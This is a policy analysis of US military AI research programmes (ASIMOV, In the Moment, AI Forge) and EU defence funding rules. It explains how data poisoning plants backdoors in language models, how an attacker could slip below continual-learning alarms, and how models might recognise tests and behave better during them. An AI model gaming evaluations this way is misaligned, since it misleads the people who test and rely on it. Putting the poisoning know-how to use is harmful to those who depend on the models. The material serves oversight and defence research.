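The failure was predictable because the listed conditions for engaging a target concern only the drone's confidence in what it has detected. A test that counted completed missions would have given this drone a high score, but REBAR exposed the problem. The separate scores also showed that the drone could recognise civilians but failed to act on that information, so a better camera would not help.

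For each check, REBAR uses a table to convert features of the scene to a difficulty between 0 and 100. In the published example, on recognising vehicles, the features are rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the hours from midday, so the ratings reflect how hard it is to see rather than how hard the decision is morally. The difficulty of the whole scene is the lowest of the ratings, so that no system gets credit for more than it has proved. Thick fog is rated 100 and midday 10, so thick fog at midday counts as 10, and a drone that fails in it will appear to have failed an easy test.

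A failure can raise a system's REBAR score. Suppose a system faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the lowest difficulty, with 100% confidence. If it fails only the easiest, REBAR uses the lower of the remaining two, so the score rises to 50 and confidence falls to 67%. Without the confidence figure, the score makes the worse performance look better. Diller and colleagues chose this method to record successes and failures separately.

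They also acknowledge that the checks take experts a lot of work to write, and that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Philosophers and lawyers often object that a single ethical score hides the moral choice made in weighting its parts. The illustration below uses invented numbers to compare two systems. System A breaks off an attack whenever it detects a possible civilian nearby, even after the commander has lawfully confirmed the order. System B carries out nearly every lawful order but puts civilians at greater risk. Higher scores are better on every line.

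| Illustration (invented scores from 0 to 100) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risk to civilians low | 90 | 60 |
| Obeying lawful orders | 60 | 95 |
| Handling uncertainty | 80 | 70 |
| **Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%** | **82** | **69** |
| **Total with weights of 20%, 60% and 20%** | **70** | **83** |

The first total for System A is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 82. Moving 40 percentage points of weight from civilians to orders puts System B ahead, although neither system has changed. An official who saw only the totals could believe that engineers had discovered which weapon was more ethical, when the ranking depended on the choice of weights.

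The same thing happens in published research. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass, University of New South Wales researchers with some Pentagon funding, scored an imaginary autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The first scenario scored 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. With weights of 54% and 46%, the first scenario ranked as the better place to use the weapon, by 9.94 to 8.92. With weights of 7% and 93%, the second won by 9.86 to 4.77. The ranking changes when protecting friendly forces has a weight of about 46%, so a small disagreement about the weights near that point could reverse it.

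Akay and colleagues calculated both sets of weights from how much each score varied across simulated situations, not from anyone's view of how much civilians matter. For the second set, they compared this variation with an expert's expectations. They reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less, because they do not help to tell the scenarios apart. That makes sense for someone who has to pick one of the options, but it would be a terrible rule for deciding whether any of them is acceptable. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has already approved the scales, and they leave principles that nobody can measure to the commander's judgement.

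### Can people argue better about weights they can see?

Supporters of measurement can reply that the trade-off exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A commander who approves a strike has implicitly decided that its military value justifies the danger to civilians. Officials who approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09 make a similar judgement, and the directive does not require them to state how much extra risk they would accept for a more obedient machine. If the weights are written down, a lawyer can object to them and anyone can redo the calculation. DARPA asked bidders to discuss their weighting in detail where appropriate.

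The illustration partly supports this reply. With the weight for uncertainty fixed at 20%, System A scores higher if civilians get more weight than orders, and System B scores higher if they get less. Knowing this is more useful to an official than knowing either system's total score, and nobody could have worked it out from a commander's unstated instincts.

Besides choosing the weights, someone had to decide that System B's conduct towards civilians deserved 60 points instead of 30. Adding the scores together also lets good obedience make up for danger to civilians, which many people would reject however the two were weighted. One remedy is to require a minimum score, such as 70 points for civilian risk, which System B would fail whatever the weights. Judging each system by its lowest score would not separate them, because both have a lowest score of 60, System A for obedience and System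 B for civilian risk.

Explicit weights are an improvement only if people outside the project can see them and someone accountable for the weapon chose them. DARPA has been inconsistent about openness. The call for proposals said teams would probably need permission to publish, while the December 2024 announcement promised public work and tools "open to the world". REBAR lets its users change the difficulty tables to suit their needs. Two military offices could therefore give the same drone different scores, and each score would be hard to interpret without the tables used to produce it.

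### In the Moment and the decisions of trusted people

A sister programme, In the Moment, takes its values from people. DARPA launched it to develop algorithms for decisions on which trusted experts disagree, beginning with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first (DARPA, 2022). Researchers give people difficult scenarios and record how their decisions vary. They then give an algorithm the same scenarios and measure how closely its choices match those people's decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to the algorithm.

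*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces triage scenarios in which each answer shows a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, fairness or attention to protocol. A researcher can set a target level and check whether a language model picks the matching answer. In Kitware's version of the technology, a language model rates each option on the chosen attributes and a separate statistical step selects an option. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says this makes the reasons for a choice easier to follow.

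One of the attributes is "moral desert", or how much a patient deserves help. *ALIGN* (2025) describes two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has worse injuries, and an ordinary model chooses to treat him first. When researchers set the model to high moral desert, it chooses the other person and gives that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

The main evaluation involved military medical staff, most of them combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four attributes:

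- how much people favour patients who were not to blame for the situation
- how much they favour members of their own unit
- how much weight they give to their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have

Each participant then saw decisions by three AIs: one close to their own profile, one far from it and an unadjusted baseline. Participants did not set any of the values themselves. The adjusted AI matched its target better than the baseline did on all four attributes. Participants also trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the link was weak. The correlation was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

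The result for delegation looks much stronger. When the 64 participants had to choose between the baseline and an AI adjusted to several attributes, they chose the adjusted AI 85% of the time. But because they had to pick one of the two, the result doesn't show whether a medic would rather keep the decision, which is the question that matters under Turek's definition.

Even an algorithm perfectly aligned with a person can make wrong decisions. Suppose a medic regularly treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy. An algorithm that copied the medic would score well and might earn the medic's trust. Yet under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. In the Moment can measure whether an algorithm's priorities match a person's, but someone else must check whether those priorities are lawful.

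DARPA had planned to follow small-unit triage with mass-casualty events, according to Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence*. But Kitware reported in January 2026 that the programme's second phase deals with cybersecurity, where the competing values include keeping data secret and keeping systems running. DARPA now aims for people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from a goal of 60%. This is an odd target for research on trust, since a person who understands a machine's limits should sometimes refuse to delegate. ACE, the air-combat programme, did aim to calibrate trust as well as increase it.

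### Does the law leave room for a score?

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no official formula for comparing the two. A bridge may have great military value on the morning an enemy column has to cross it and little the next day, while an attack would endanger the families living beside it just as much on either day. A commander has to judge this with the information available at the time. Whoever writes a simulated scenario has to fix the bridge's value in advance, so the test measures how closely the system's decisions match the writer's judgment.

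This is a serious objection to any claim that a high score makes a weapon lawful, but a much weaker one to using a benchmark to find failures. If a drone marks targets beside bystanders it has already recognised, testers can see the problem without a theory of proportionality. A bad result in a fair test is a good reason to keep a weapon out of service, but passing the test covers only the situations that the testers thought of.

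Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has a more basic objection. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative", and that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them. This argument works better against building a moral machine than against testing one, because a tester can count a drone's harmful decisions without assuming it has moral character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told the magazine that the agency was not assuming a computer could capture ethics. She thought it would be useful to find out more definitively whether one can.

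Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the University of New South Wales (UNSW) team, defends ASIMOV on the practical ground that it could evaluate particular systems, whereas international discussion of autonomous weapons has stayed very general (UNSW, 2025). A missile-defence gun at sea and a drone hunting vehicles in a city raise very different problems, and people can easily miss these differences when they debate "autonomous weapons" as a whole.

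### Might a benchmark make the weapons more acceptable?

An ethics score could also help to sell a weapon. A manufacturer could advertise a high readiness level, and a minister could cite it in parliament, without mentioning which situations the test left out. DARPA's call gives critics some grounds for this worry. In it, DARPA notes that technologies such as wifi and Bluetooth needed standards before they could spread, and says similar standards for autonomy would be "critical to wider acceptance" in military and civilian use.

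The choice of contractors adds to the suspicion. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all make weapons, and a philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying RTX's predecessor, Raytheon, to work out the ethics of AI weapons was like a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Asaro was less surprised and said such companies set the ethical terms for their weapons anyway. Arms makers do know how their systems work, and DARPA has a government team to check the results, but that team answers to the same department that wants to buy the weapons.

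Refusing to measure whether autonomous weapons can act ethically would probably not stop the Pentagon from buying them. DARPA planned to spend $5 million on ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. Defense One reported that the Pentagon wants $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from $226 million in 2026. The 2027 request is 2,000 times ASIMOV's planned spending for both years combined, so the purchases seem unlikely to depend on an ethics benchmark. False reassurance is more dangerous once the weapons exist and a commander has to decide whether to send one into a town. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for ASIMOV funding, fears that soldiers will excuse a killing by saying that the computer told them to.

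A benchmark would be harder to dismiss as public relations if a bad score had consequences. The Pentagon could, for example, require a minimum score before the senior review under Directive 3000.09, or forbid the use of a system in the conditions where it failed. DARPA proposed neither and said it was not writing a formal standard, though it organised the research so that a later Pentagon programme could write one.

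### ASIMOV after two years

CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so a full 24 months would have ended in autumn 2026. DARPA had planned to select the best parts of the benchmarks after the first year and perhaps drop some teams. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, does not show which teams went on to the second phase or whether the work has finished. The papers on SEED-SET and REBAR appeared in March and May 2026, but they may report work from the first phase.

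So far, policy has mainly shaped the research, rather than the other way round. DARPA took the five principles from the Pentagon and named Directive 3000.09 among the rules that ASIMOV's scenarios should reflect. The current version of the directive was already a year old when the programme opened, and no later rule is known to cite ASIMOV's results.

If the Pentagon's rewrite of the directive keeps the call for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, ASIMOV's difficulty ratings could help specify the conditions in which a weapon must meet them. If it drops the ethical principles, the teams will have built their benchmarks on standards that the department no longer applies to its weapons. Military testers would also need results for equipment that the forces might buy, but the researchers themselves programmed the drone that failed REBAR's bystander test.

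## AI Forge: military priorities for research on frontier AI

AI Forge is a US programme that will pay universities to study frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to build. DARPA leads it, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) as co-leader. Whereas ASIMOV gave seven teams one problem about weapons, AI Forge has a list of problems drawn up with military agencies and AI companies, and DARPA has invited universities across the country to work on them. Many of the problems also interest civilian AI safety researchers, so the programme is a useful case for examining whether military money changes what scientists study.

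### From one sentence to a programme

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for the whole government. In one sentence on page 9, the plan recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan's reason was that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on the model where lives are at stake.

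CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the civilian measurement agency that ran TrojAI's tests. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it CAISSI to match the new official term "super intelligence". It will be industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

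Some civilian policy groups also wanted this kind of research. Before the plan came out, a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* urged the White House to make AI assurance and security a research priority, and mentioned DARPA as one agency with relevant expertise. Afterwards, Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the DARPA programme and hoped it would take on topics that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI systems. One of DARPA's challenges later covered that topic, but O'Brien's comment may not have influenced the choice, since many others were already interested in it.

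DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to turn the three topics into specific problems. Eight frontier AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and staff from NSF and NIST. In its accounts of the workshop, DARPA does not name the companies or mention any universities among the participants, although universities are to do the research.

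In June, DARPA released the resulting report, *AI Forge*, which sets out fifteen challenges, five for each topic. It plans to revise the list every six months. In the launch notice, *AI Forge* (2026), the agency argued that many of these problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. Programme manager Matthew Marge wrote more bluntly in his slides for an August conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), that the market "will not solve this organically".

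That argument is only partly convincing. Few commercial customers need evidence that would satisfy a military certification official. But any business that lets an AI agent read its email needs protection against manipulation, and several frontier companies already have interpretability teams. DARPA tells companies that joining will "expand national security credibility" and help them shape how the government verifies future systems. Both would be commercially useful to a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon.

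In June, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute, allowing one reply per institution, and received nearly 130 replies. The agency said this response "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The replies are weak evidence of that demand, because each took at most eight pages and put the university on a list of potential partners. Universities may have replied because they agree with DARPA's priorities or because they want funding.

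By October 2026 a second list had replaced the first on the programme's website, which the company GovSignals runs. The new list has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth research area, assurance, which covers the evidence needed to justify trusting a system with a particular job.

| Research area | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | 2: predicting failures early, and establishing their causes |
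| Control | 5 challenges | 3: keeping authority over AI agents as goals and abilities change |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 challenges | 2: withstanding adaptive enemies, and recovering after an attack |
| Assurance | – | 2: checking science beyond human expertise, and keeping a system's safety case up to date |

The second list focuses more on what happens after a system enters service. For example, the June challenges on robustness were mostly about resisting attack, while one of the new challenges assumes that some attacks will succeed.

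### Who chooses the projects

Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, publishes each call, collects the applications and negotiates contracts with the winners. A Governing Council led by DARPA and NSF makes the decisions.

Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, on one challenge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners from among them. Winners have 12 months to do the work and must demonstrate the results to the council. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its June request to universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million, including overheads. Computing and access to models come on top of that.

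AI companies form the programme's scientific advisory board and are to supply computing and credits for using their models. DARPA also warned universities that company representatives might see their June replies as part of a technical review. Companies helped to define the problems, though the council makes the final choice, and they will be free to use most of the results. Involving companies is a sensible way to give academics access to models they could never train themselves, but a team that depends on a company for access might hesitate to expose a serious weakness in that company's model.

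GovSignals' *AI Forge* noted that the first round had closed by late August. At that time the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and no award from the first round is publicly known. A project that began in December 2026 would end in December 2027, by which time DARPA should have revised its list about twice more. This pace suits a field in which models go out of date within months, but it is harder on doctoral students, who typically need about five years to finish a degree and whose subject could stop being a priority for the programme after one.

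### Finding what causes a model's answer

The first interpretability challenge is to show which parts of a model cause a decision and predict how those parts will behave under stress. DARPA complains that many current methods find only correlations. Suppose a group of values inside an image model rises whenever a photograph contains a tank. The model may be using those values to recognise tanks, or the values may respond to churned mud, which often appears in the same photographs, and have no effect on the answer.

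Researchers can tell the difference by intervening in the model, using a method known as activation patching. They run the model on a photograph with a tank and save its internal values. Then they run it on a matching photograph without the tank, but replace the values of one component with the saved ones. If the component matters, the model's score for "tank" should rise. The size of the effect is

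effect = (s₃ − s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is the score with the tank, s₂ the score without it and s₃ the score without it after the replacement. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the effect is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 75%. That one component was enough to restore three-quarters of the difference.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it applies to one pair of photographs. Also, if two components carry the same signal, switching off either one may change nothing because the other stands in for it, and a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly dismiss both. Testing them in pairs would reveal the mistake, but a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs. Testing larger groups is infeasible without some way of guessing which ones to try. DARPA therefore wants methods that work on big models as well as in small academic demonstrations.

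Knowing where something happens in a model may not tell an engineer how to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and three colleagues used a related technique to find where a language model seemed to store facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. A year later Peter Hase and colleagues found that these locations were a poor guide to which layer to edit to change a fact.

Predicting a model's failures is an even harder test, and a good one. A research team could study a model's internals, forecast the situations in which it will fail, and then run it in those situations. A second team could make forecasts from the model's past answers alone. If the first team's forecasts are no more accurate than the second's, studying the internals may have produced an interesting explanation, but it has not helped the operator.

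### Limiting the damage from poisoned data

TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models, whereas one of AI Forge's robustness challenges is to develop training methods that limit the harm when some of the data is malicious. Frontier models learn from text gathered across the internet, and DARPA thinks guaranteeing the integrity of so much data is probably impossible.

An attacker may need few files to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple one in language models of very different sizes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more dangerous one could be harder to plant.

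DARPA suggests looking for ways to put a provable limit on the influence of suspect data. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed such a method for classifiers in 2020. A fixed rule assigns each training file to one of many groups. Developers train a separate model on each group, and the models then vote on every answer. A malicious file that an attacker adds can corrupt only the model whose group it joins. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe as long as

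2m < n₁ − n₂

where m is the number of malicious files, n₁ the votes for the winner and n₂ the votes for the runner-up. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 models vote "tank" and 150 vote "truck". The gap is 650, so no set of 324 added files could change the result, whatever they contained. The guarantee does not depend on finding the files or even on knowing that an attack took place.

This remains a research problem because each of the 1,000 models learns from only a thousandth of the data, so it will be much less accurate than a single model trained on everything. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a frontier language model's abilities depend largely on the amount of text it is trained on. Its long answers are also difficult to put to a vote. Developers could apply the method only to the last stage of training, where data sets are smaller, but an attacker could still poison the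 earlier stages. DARPA asks researchers to state which kinds of poisoning, and which stages, their defences cover.

### Checking science that experts cannot check

Another challenge concerns AI that does scientific research on a computer. DARPA expects such systems to surpass human specialists and wants to know how anyone could then judge their results. The difficulty varies by subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language. Testing a proposed explanation for why a material fails at high temperature, however, may take months of laboratory work, and an AI system can produce thousands of such explanations in a day.

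AI judges could do the first sorting, but even a fairly accurate judge gives poor results when most hypotheses are false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and that a judge accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 45 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so only 32% of the hypotheses it accepts are true. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about 40 true hypotheses and 10 false ones, raising the share to about 81%.

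The second judge adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and two language models trained on the same papers may well do so. In the worst case, the share stays at 32% while scientists feel more confident because two judges agreed. Developers need to measure how often their judges make the same mistakes. They can test the judges on a mix of real and deliberately false hypotheses, or on discoveries that scientists confirmed after the judges' training ended. Neither test shows how the judges would perform on questions beyond human knowledge, where DARPA most wants to use them.

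DARPA also wants the system under test to provide a "traceable evidence package" with each result, so that people can follow the steps and repeat the work. This would let specialists find errors in a discovery they could never have made themselves. The second list includes the same challenge under assurance.

### What AI Forge shares with civilian safety research

Civilian researchers in universities, companies, non-profits and government institutes study how to stop AI systems from causing harm, including by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Much of DARPA's June report covers the same problems. DARPA warns about misspecified goals, the fault behind OpenAI's boat-racing program, and about models that learn a goal which works in training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. Both groups want to understand what happens inside a model. Both also worry that a model could recognise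 a test and behave better during it than in use, which would make the result worthless to hospitals and armies alike.

Shared tests are also the most likely way for AI Forge to affect rules. DARPA wants robustness benchmarks credible enough to support decisions on certification and deployment. US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's AI office, which are among the programme's military sponsors, could apply such benchmarks to their own systems, and CAISSI could use them to test commercial models. So far, though, policy has influenced research rather than the other way round.

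The control area broadly covers building AI that reliably does what people intend, stays open to correction and remains under human oversight as its abilities grow. Few civilian safety researchers would object to these goals. They differ from DARPA more over whose intentions count. Companies that sell AI to the public usually train it to help users but refuse certain requests. None of DARPA's fifteen challenges is about when a model should refuse its operator. An agent that accurately carried out an unlawful order would count as a success if it were judged only by how well it followed the operator's intent.

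Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. If software replaces some of those soldiers, that safeguard disappears unless somebody builds a substitute. Military lawyers could reply that commanders are responsible for the legality of their orders, and that a model that second-guesses them is itself dangerous. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits raised a similar question.

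Speed is another difference. DARPA notes that military systems may act faster than traditional human oversight allows, and it repeatedly asks for safeguards that do not impede the mission. Civilian developers dislike delays too, but most of their products can stop and wait for a person without anyone getting hurt. A missile-defence system that pauses because it is unsure may let the missile through. Military researchers therefore cannot simply copy civilian safeguards, because one that is sensible in an office can be dangerous on a ship. A company that adopted a safeguard designed for combat might likewise accept more risk than it needs to.

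### Learning in the field

DARPA's most contestable judgement concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. Companies usually fix a model's weights before release, so that people use the same version that testers examined. The June report "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when conditions change. The war in Ukraine gives this some support, since both sides have repeatedly changed their drones and jamming within weeks.

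The risk is that an enemy can also teach the model. If software rejects only updates that lower accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points from the previous version, an attacker who stays just below that limit could take about 20 points off the model's accuracy in 200 updates without setting off an alarm. Comparing each version with the original would catch this, but it would also block useful learning, because a model that has adapted to a new kind of camouflage ought to differ from the original. DARPA wants methods that can distinguish a real change in the world from a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, and remove the effect of malicious data without retraining from scratch.

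Continual learning is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's rules. Under Directive 3000.09, big changes to a weapon's software lead to new tests and sometimes a new senior review. If a model learns every day, no single change might be big enough to trigger either, yet the system could be very different by the end of the year. Officials would need to decide how much accumulated change should trigger new tests or a review.

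DARPA may be right about the benefits, but it gave no figures for either side of the comparison. A researcher who thinks weapons should not learn in combat could use the funding to look for security flaws in continual learning, but could not easily use it to argue against the capability itself. No heading in the second list mentions continual learning, although a project on adaptive enemies could include it.

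### Strategic Computing and the older argument

US universities argued about military funding long before AI Forge. During the Vietnam War students protested against weapons research on campus, and in 1973 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave up control of a laboratory that designed missile guidance. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Lawmakers relaxed the wording a year later, but scientists and DARPA officials learned from the experience to explain research in terms of its military use.

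DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 is the closest precedent for AI Forge. It was a response to Japan's recently announced and ambitious project to build intelligent computers, and it cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, air force pilots an electronic assistant and the navy a system to help manage battles. It expected these applications to steer research on vision, speech and reasoning in useful directions.

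In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody could rely on such systems in situations their designers had not foreseen, and that more research would not remove the danger of letting them make military decisions. Much of AI Forge's list is an attempt to solve the problem they described. DARPA now accepts that models can fail badly in unfamiliar situations, but treats this as a reason for more research.

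Strategic Computing did steer research, with mixed results. It did not produce the planned machine intelligence, and DARPA dropped the army vehicle before the end of the decade. But it also funded a generation of parallel computers and work at Carnegie Mellon University on self-driving vans, including one that a small neural network learned to steer in the late 1980s. Civilian cars eventually benefited from this work, though the people who set the military goals had not planned that. Nobody can say what the same scientists would have done with $1 billion and a free choice of projects.

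### Reading the Pentagon's requests

Suchman returned to the subject four decades later in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), written with David Gray Widder and Sireesh Gururaja. The paper examines the language of grant solicitations that the Pentagon issued between 2007 and 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers. It covers how the solicitations distinguish basic from applied research, how their wording changed, and, through a smaller set from DARPA, what the agency hoped to do with AI on the battlefield.

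Widder, Gururaja and Suchman found that even calls for basic research drew scientists into a warfighting agenda. They also identified a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which an agency's solicitation lists progress in military technology, then presents a remaining problem as the reason for more research. In their view, influence runs both ways, because academics help the agencies decide what to ask for. They argue that the label "basic" spares scientists from moral questions they would face if the military purpose were more obvious.

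A student researching why a model gives the answers it does could reasonably see AI Forge as ordinary computer science, while its sponsors see a tool for military operators. The first round accepts only fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Yet the June report begins with AI entering "warfighting functions". One of Marge's slides lists commercial progress under "The Good", a security problem under "The Bad" and AI Forge under "The Remedy".

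However, the pattern is less revealing than it first appears, because most requests for research money follow it. A cancer charity also reports progress, describes what doctors still cannot treat and asks for more money. The charge about basic research is more serious, since it concerns what scientists know about how their work is used. But a study of solicitations can only show what the Pentagon wanted, not whether researchers changed their plans to get the money or described existing plans in military language.

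### Does the money change what scientists study?

Evidence from medicine suggests that scientists are harder to redirect than critics fear. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, it took a lot of money to move scientists even slightly away from their existing work. Military funders may therefore mostly attract people already close to the subject. That still changes the field over time, since those people can hire more students than their colleagues can.

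AI researchers may also be easier to attract than biologists because they need computers that their universities cannot afford. Access to frontier models could matter more to them than a $1.5 million grant. Universities had begun to align themselves with DARPA's three research areas before any money arrived. DARPA asked each university to rank the areas by interest. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office looked for staff whose work matched those areas, according to its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

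Defenders of the programme reasonably argue that somebody should fund research on these problems. The armed forces already use commercial AI, and soldiers and civilians near the fighting are safer if engineers can detect poisoned data or explain a failure. Refusing the money would not take the models out of use or make them easier to understand. Civilian groups such as IAPS also asked for more research of this kind, so the agenda is not entirely a military invention.

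Winners are also expected to release their work under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone reuse it, including civilian safety researchers and foreign governments. GARD's public tools are a precedent. But project leaders and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. DARPA also asked universities whether they could support classified work, which suggests it wants to keep that option for later.

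Even if the research is published, people can still disagree about who should choose the questions. NSF mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it is leading AI Forge, whose topics came from the White House and a workshop of companies and security agencies. Researchers with other interests lose little if AI Forge adds to what NSF would have spent anyway. But if it replaces some of that spending, they will have fewer places to apply for funding, and because no sponsor listed them, nobody may study questions such as when a military model should refuse an order.

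An independent researcher could measure AI Forge's effect on research by comparing what teams that narrowly win funding and teams that narrowly miss it publish over the following years. The council will invite more teams to Pitch Day than it can fund, and those just above and below the cutoff should be similar. If the losing teams go on to study much the same problems with other money, DARPA will mainly have sped up work that scientists already wanted to do. A growing difference between the groups would be better evidence that DARPA is steering research than the wording of any solicitation. Riverside Research would only need to keep the council's rankings and let someone outside the programme see them.

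## Funding conditions and ethics methods in Europe, Britain and Australia

AI Forge steers research by offering money for chosen problems. The European Defence Fund, through which the European Union pays for joint defence research and development, also refuses to fund certain autonomous weapons. Australian defence scientists have designed tools that help project teams find ethical problems early, but no policy requires anyone to use them. Britain's defence ministry has a compulsory directive on AI that covers research as well as finished weapons.

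### What the European Defence Fund refuses to pay for

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) set up the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027. Its budget is now €9.45 billion, a third of it for research and the rest for development. Most projects need at least three companies or institutes from three different countries.

The regulation bars funding for projects to develop anything that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" when they choose and attack targets in "strikes against humans". The fund may still pay for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

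In *The European Defence Fund*, Anna Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament who wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. The regulation controls only what the fund pays for, so a member state can still develop or buy such weapons with its own money.

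The exclusion is also narrower than it first appears. It requires only the "possibility" of control, so a weapon might qualify for funding if an operator could step in, even if operators seldom did. It does not cover weapons that attack only equipment. The regulation defines 24 terms but not "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats at the UN have argued about for years.

The exception for defensive systems could also cause disputes. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, supervised defensive weapons are exempt from senior review only if they target equipment. The EU regulation has no such explicit limit, so an applicant might argue that a gun that automatically fires at soldiers approaching a base is a defensive countermeasure. The European Commission, which runs the fund, could reply that "countermeasure" normally refers to systems such as decoys, jammers and missile interceptors.

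The exclusion came from politicians rather than a research programme. The European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2018, and its members then pressed for the exclusion while negotiating the fund.

### How a proposal goes through the screening

Suppose companies from Finland, Poland and Spain want to develop an armed drone. They first write an ethics self-assessment, which should explain what the drone can attack and what its operator can do. Commission staff then screen the proposal with help from independent experts, some of whom must know about defence ethics. If they find a serious issue, they can order a fuller assessment.

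The design largely determines whether the drone is eligible. The regulation gives no examples, but a plain reading suggests these results:

| What the drone does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Finds and attacks unattended radars by itself | Eligible, because it does not attack people |
| Finds soldiers but attacks only after an operator confirms each target | Eligible, because a person controls both decisions |
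| Finds and attacks soldiers by itself after losing contact with its operator | Probably excluded |
| Shoots down incoming drones without asking | Eligible as a defensive countermeasure |

A drone that attacks tanks by itself is harder to classify. Its software targets vehicles, but an attack will probably kill the crew. The drone is eligible if "strikes against humans" covers only weapons that target people, but not if it covers any attack likely to kill someone.

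If the Commission accepts the proposal, it can write conditions into the funding agreement, such as keeping the operator's confirmation step in every later version. The companies must also get any required approvals from national ethics committees and data protection authorities before starting the relevant work. The Commission has to reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

Ethics is not among the six award criteria in the 2021 regulation, which concern matters such as innovation, competitiveness and cooperation across borders. A consortium that designs unusually good human control into its drone therefore gets no extra credit under those criteria, unless the assessors count that control as part of the project's technical quality.

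### Is the screening strict?

There is little public evidence either way. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that oppose the arms trade, describes the self-assessments as a box-ticking exercise by companies seeking funding. It adds that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and several members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about secrecy around the ethics checks. The regulation requires the Commission to make these checks "as transparent as possible".

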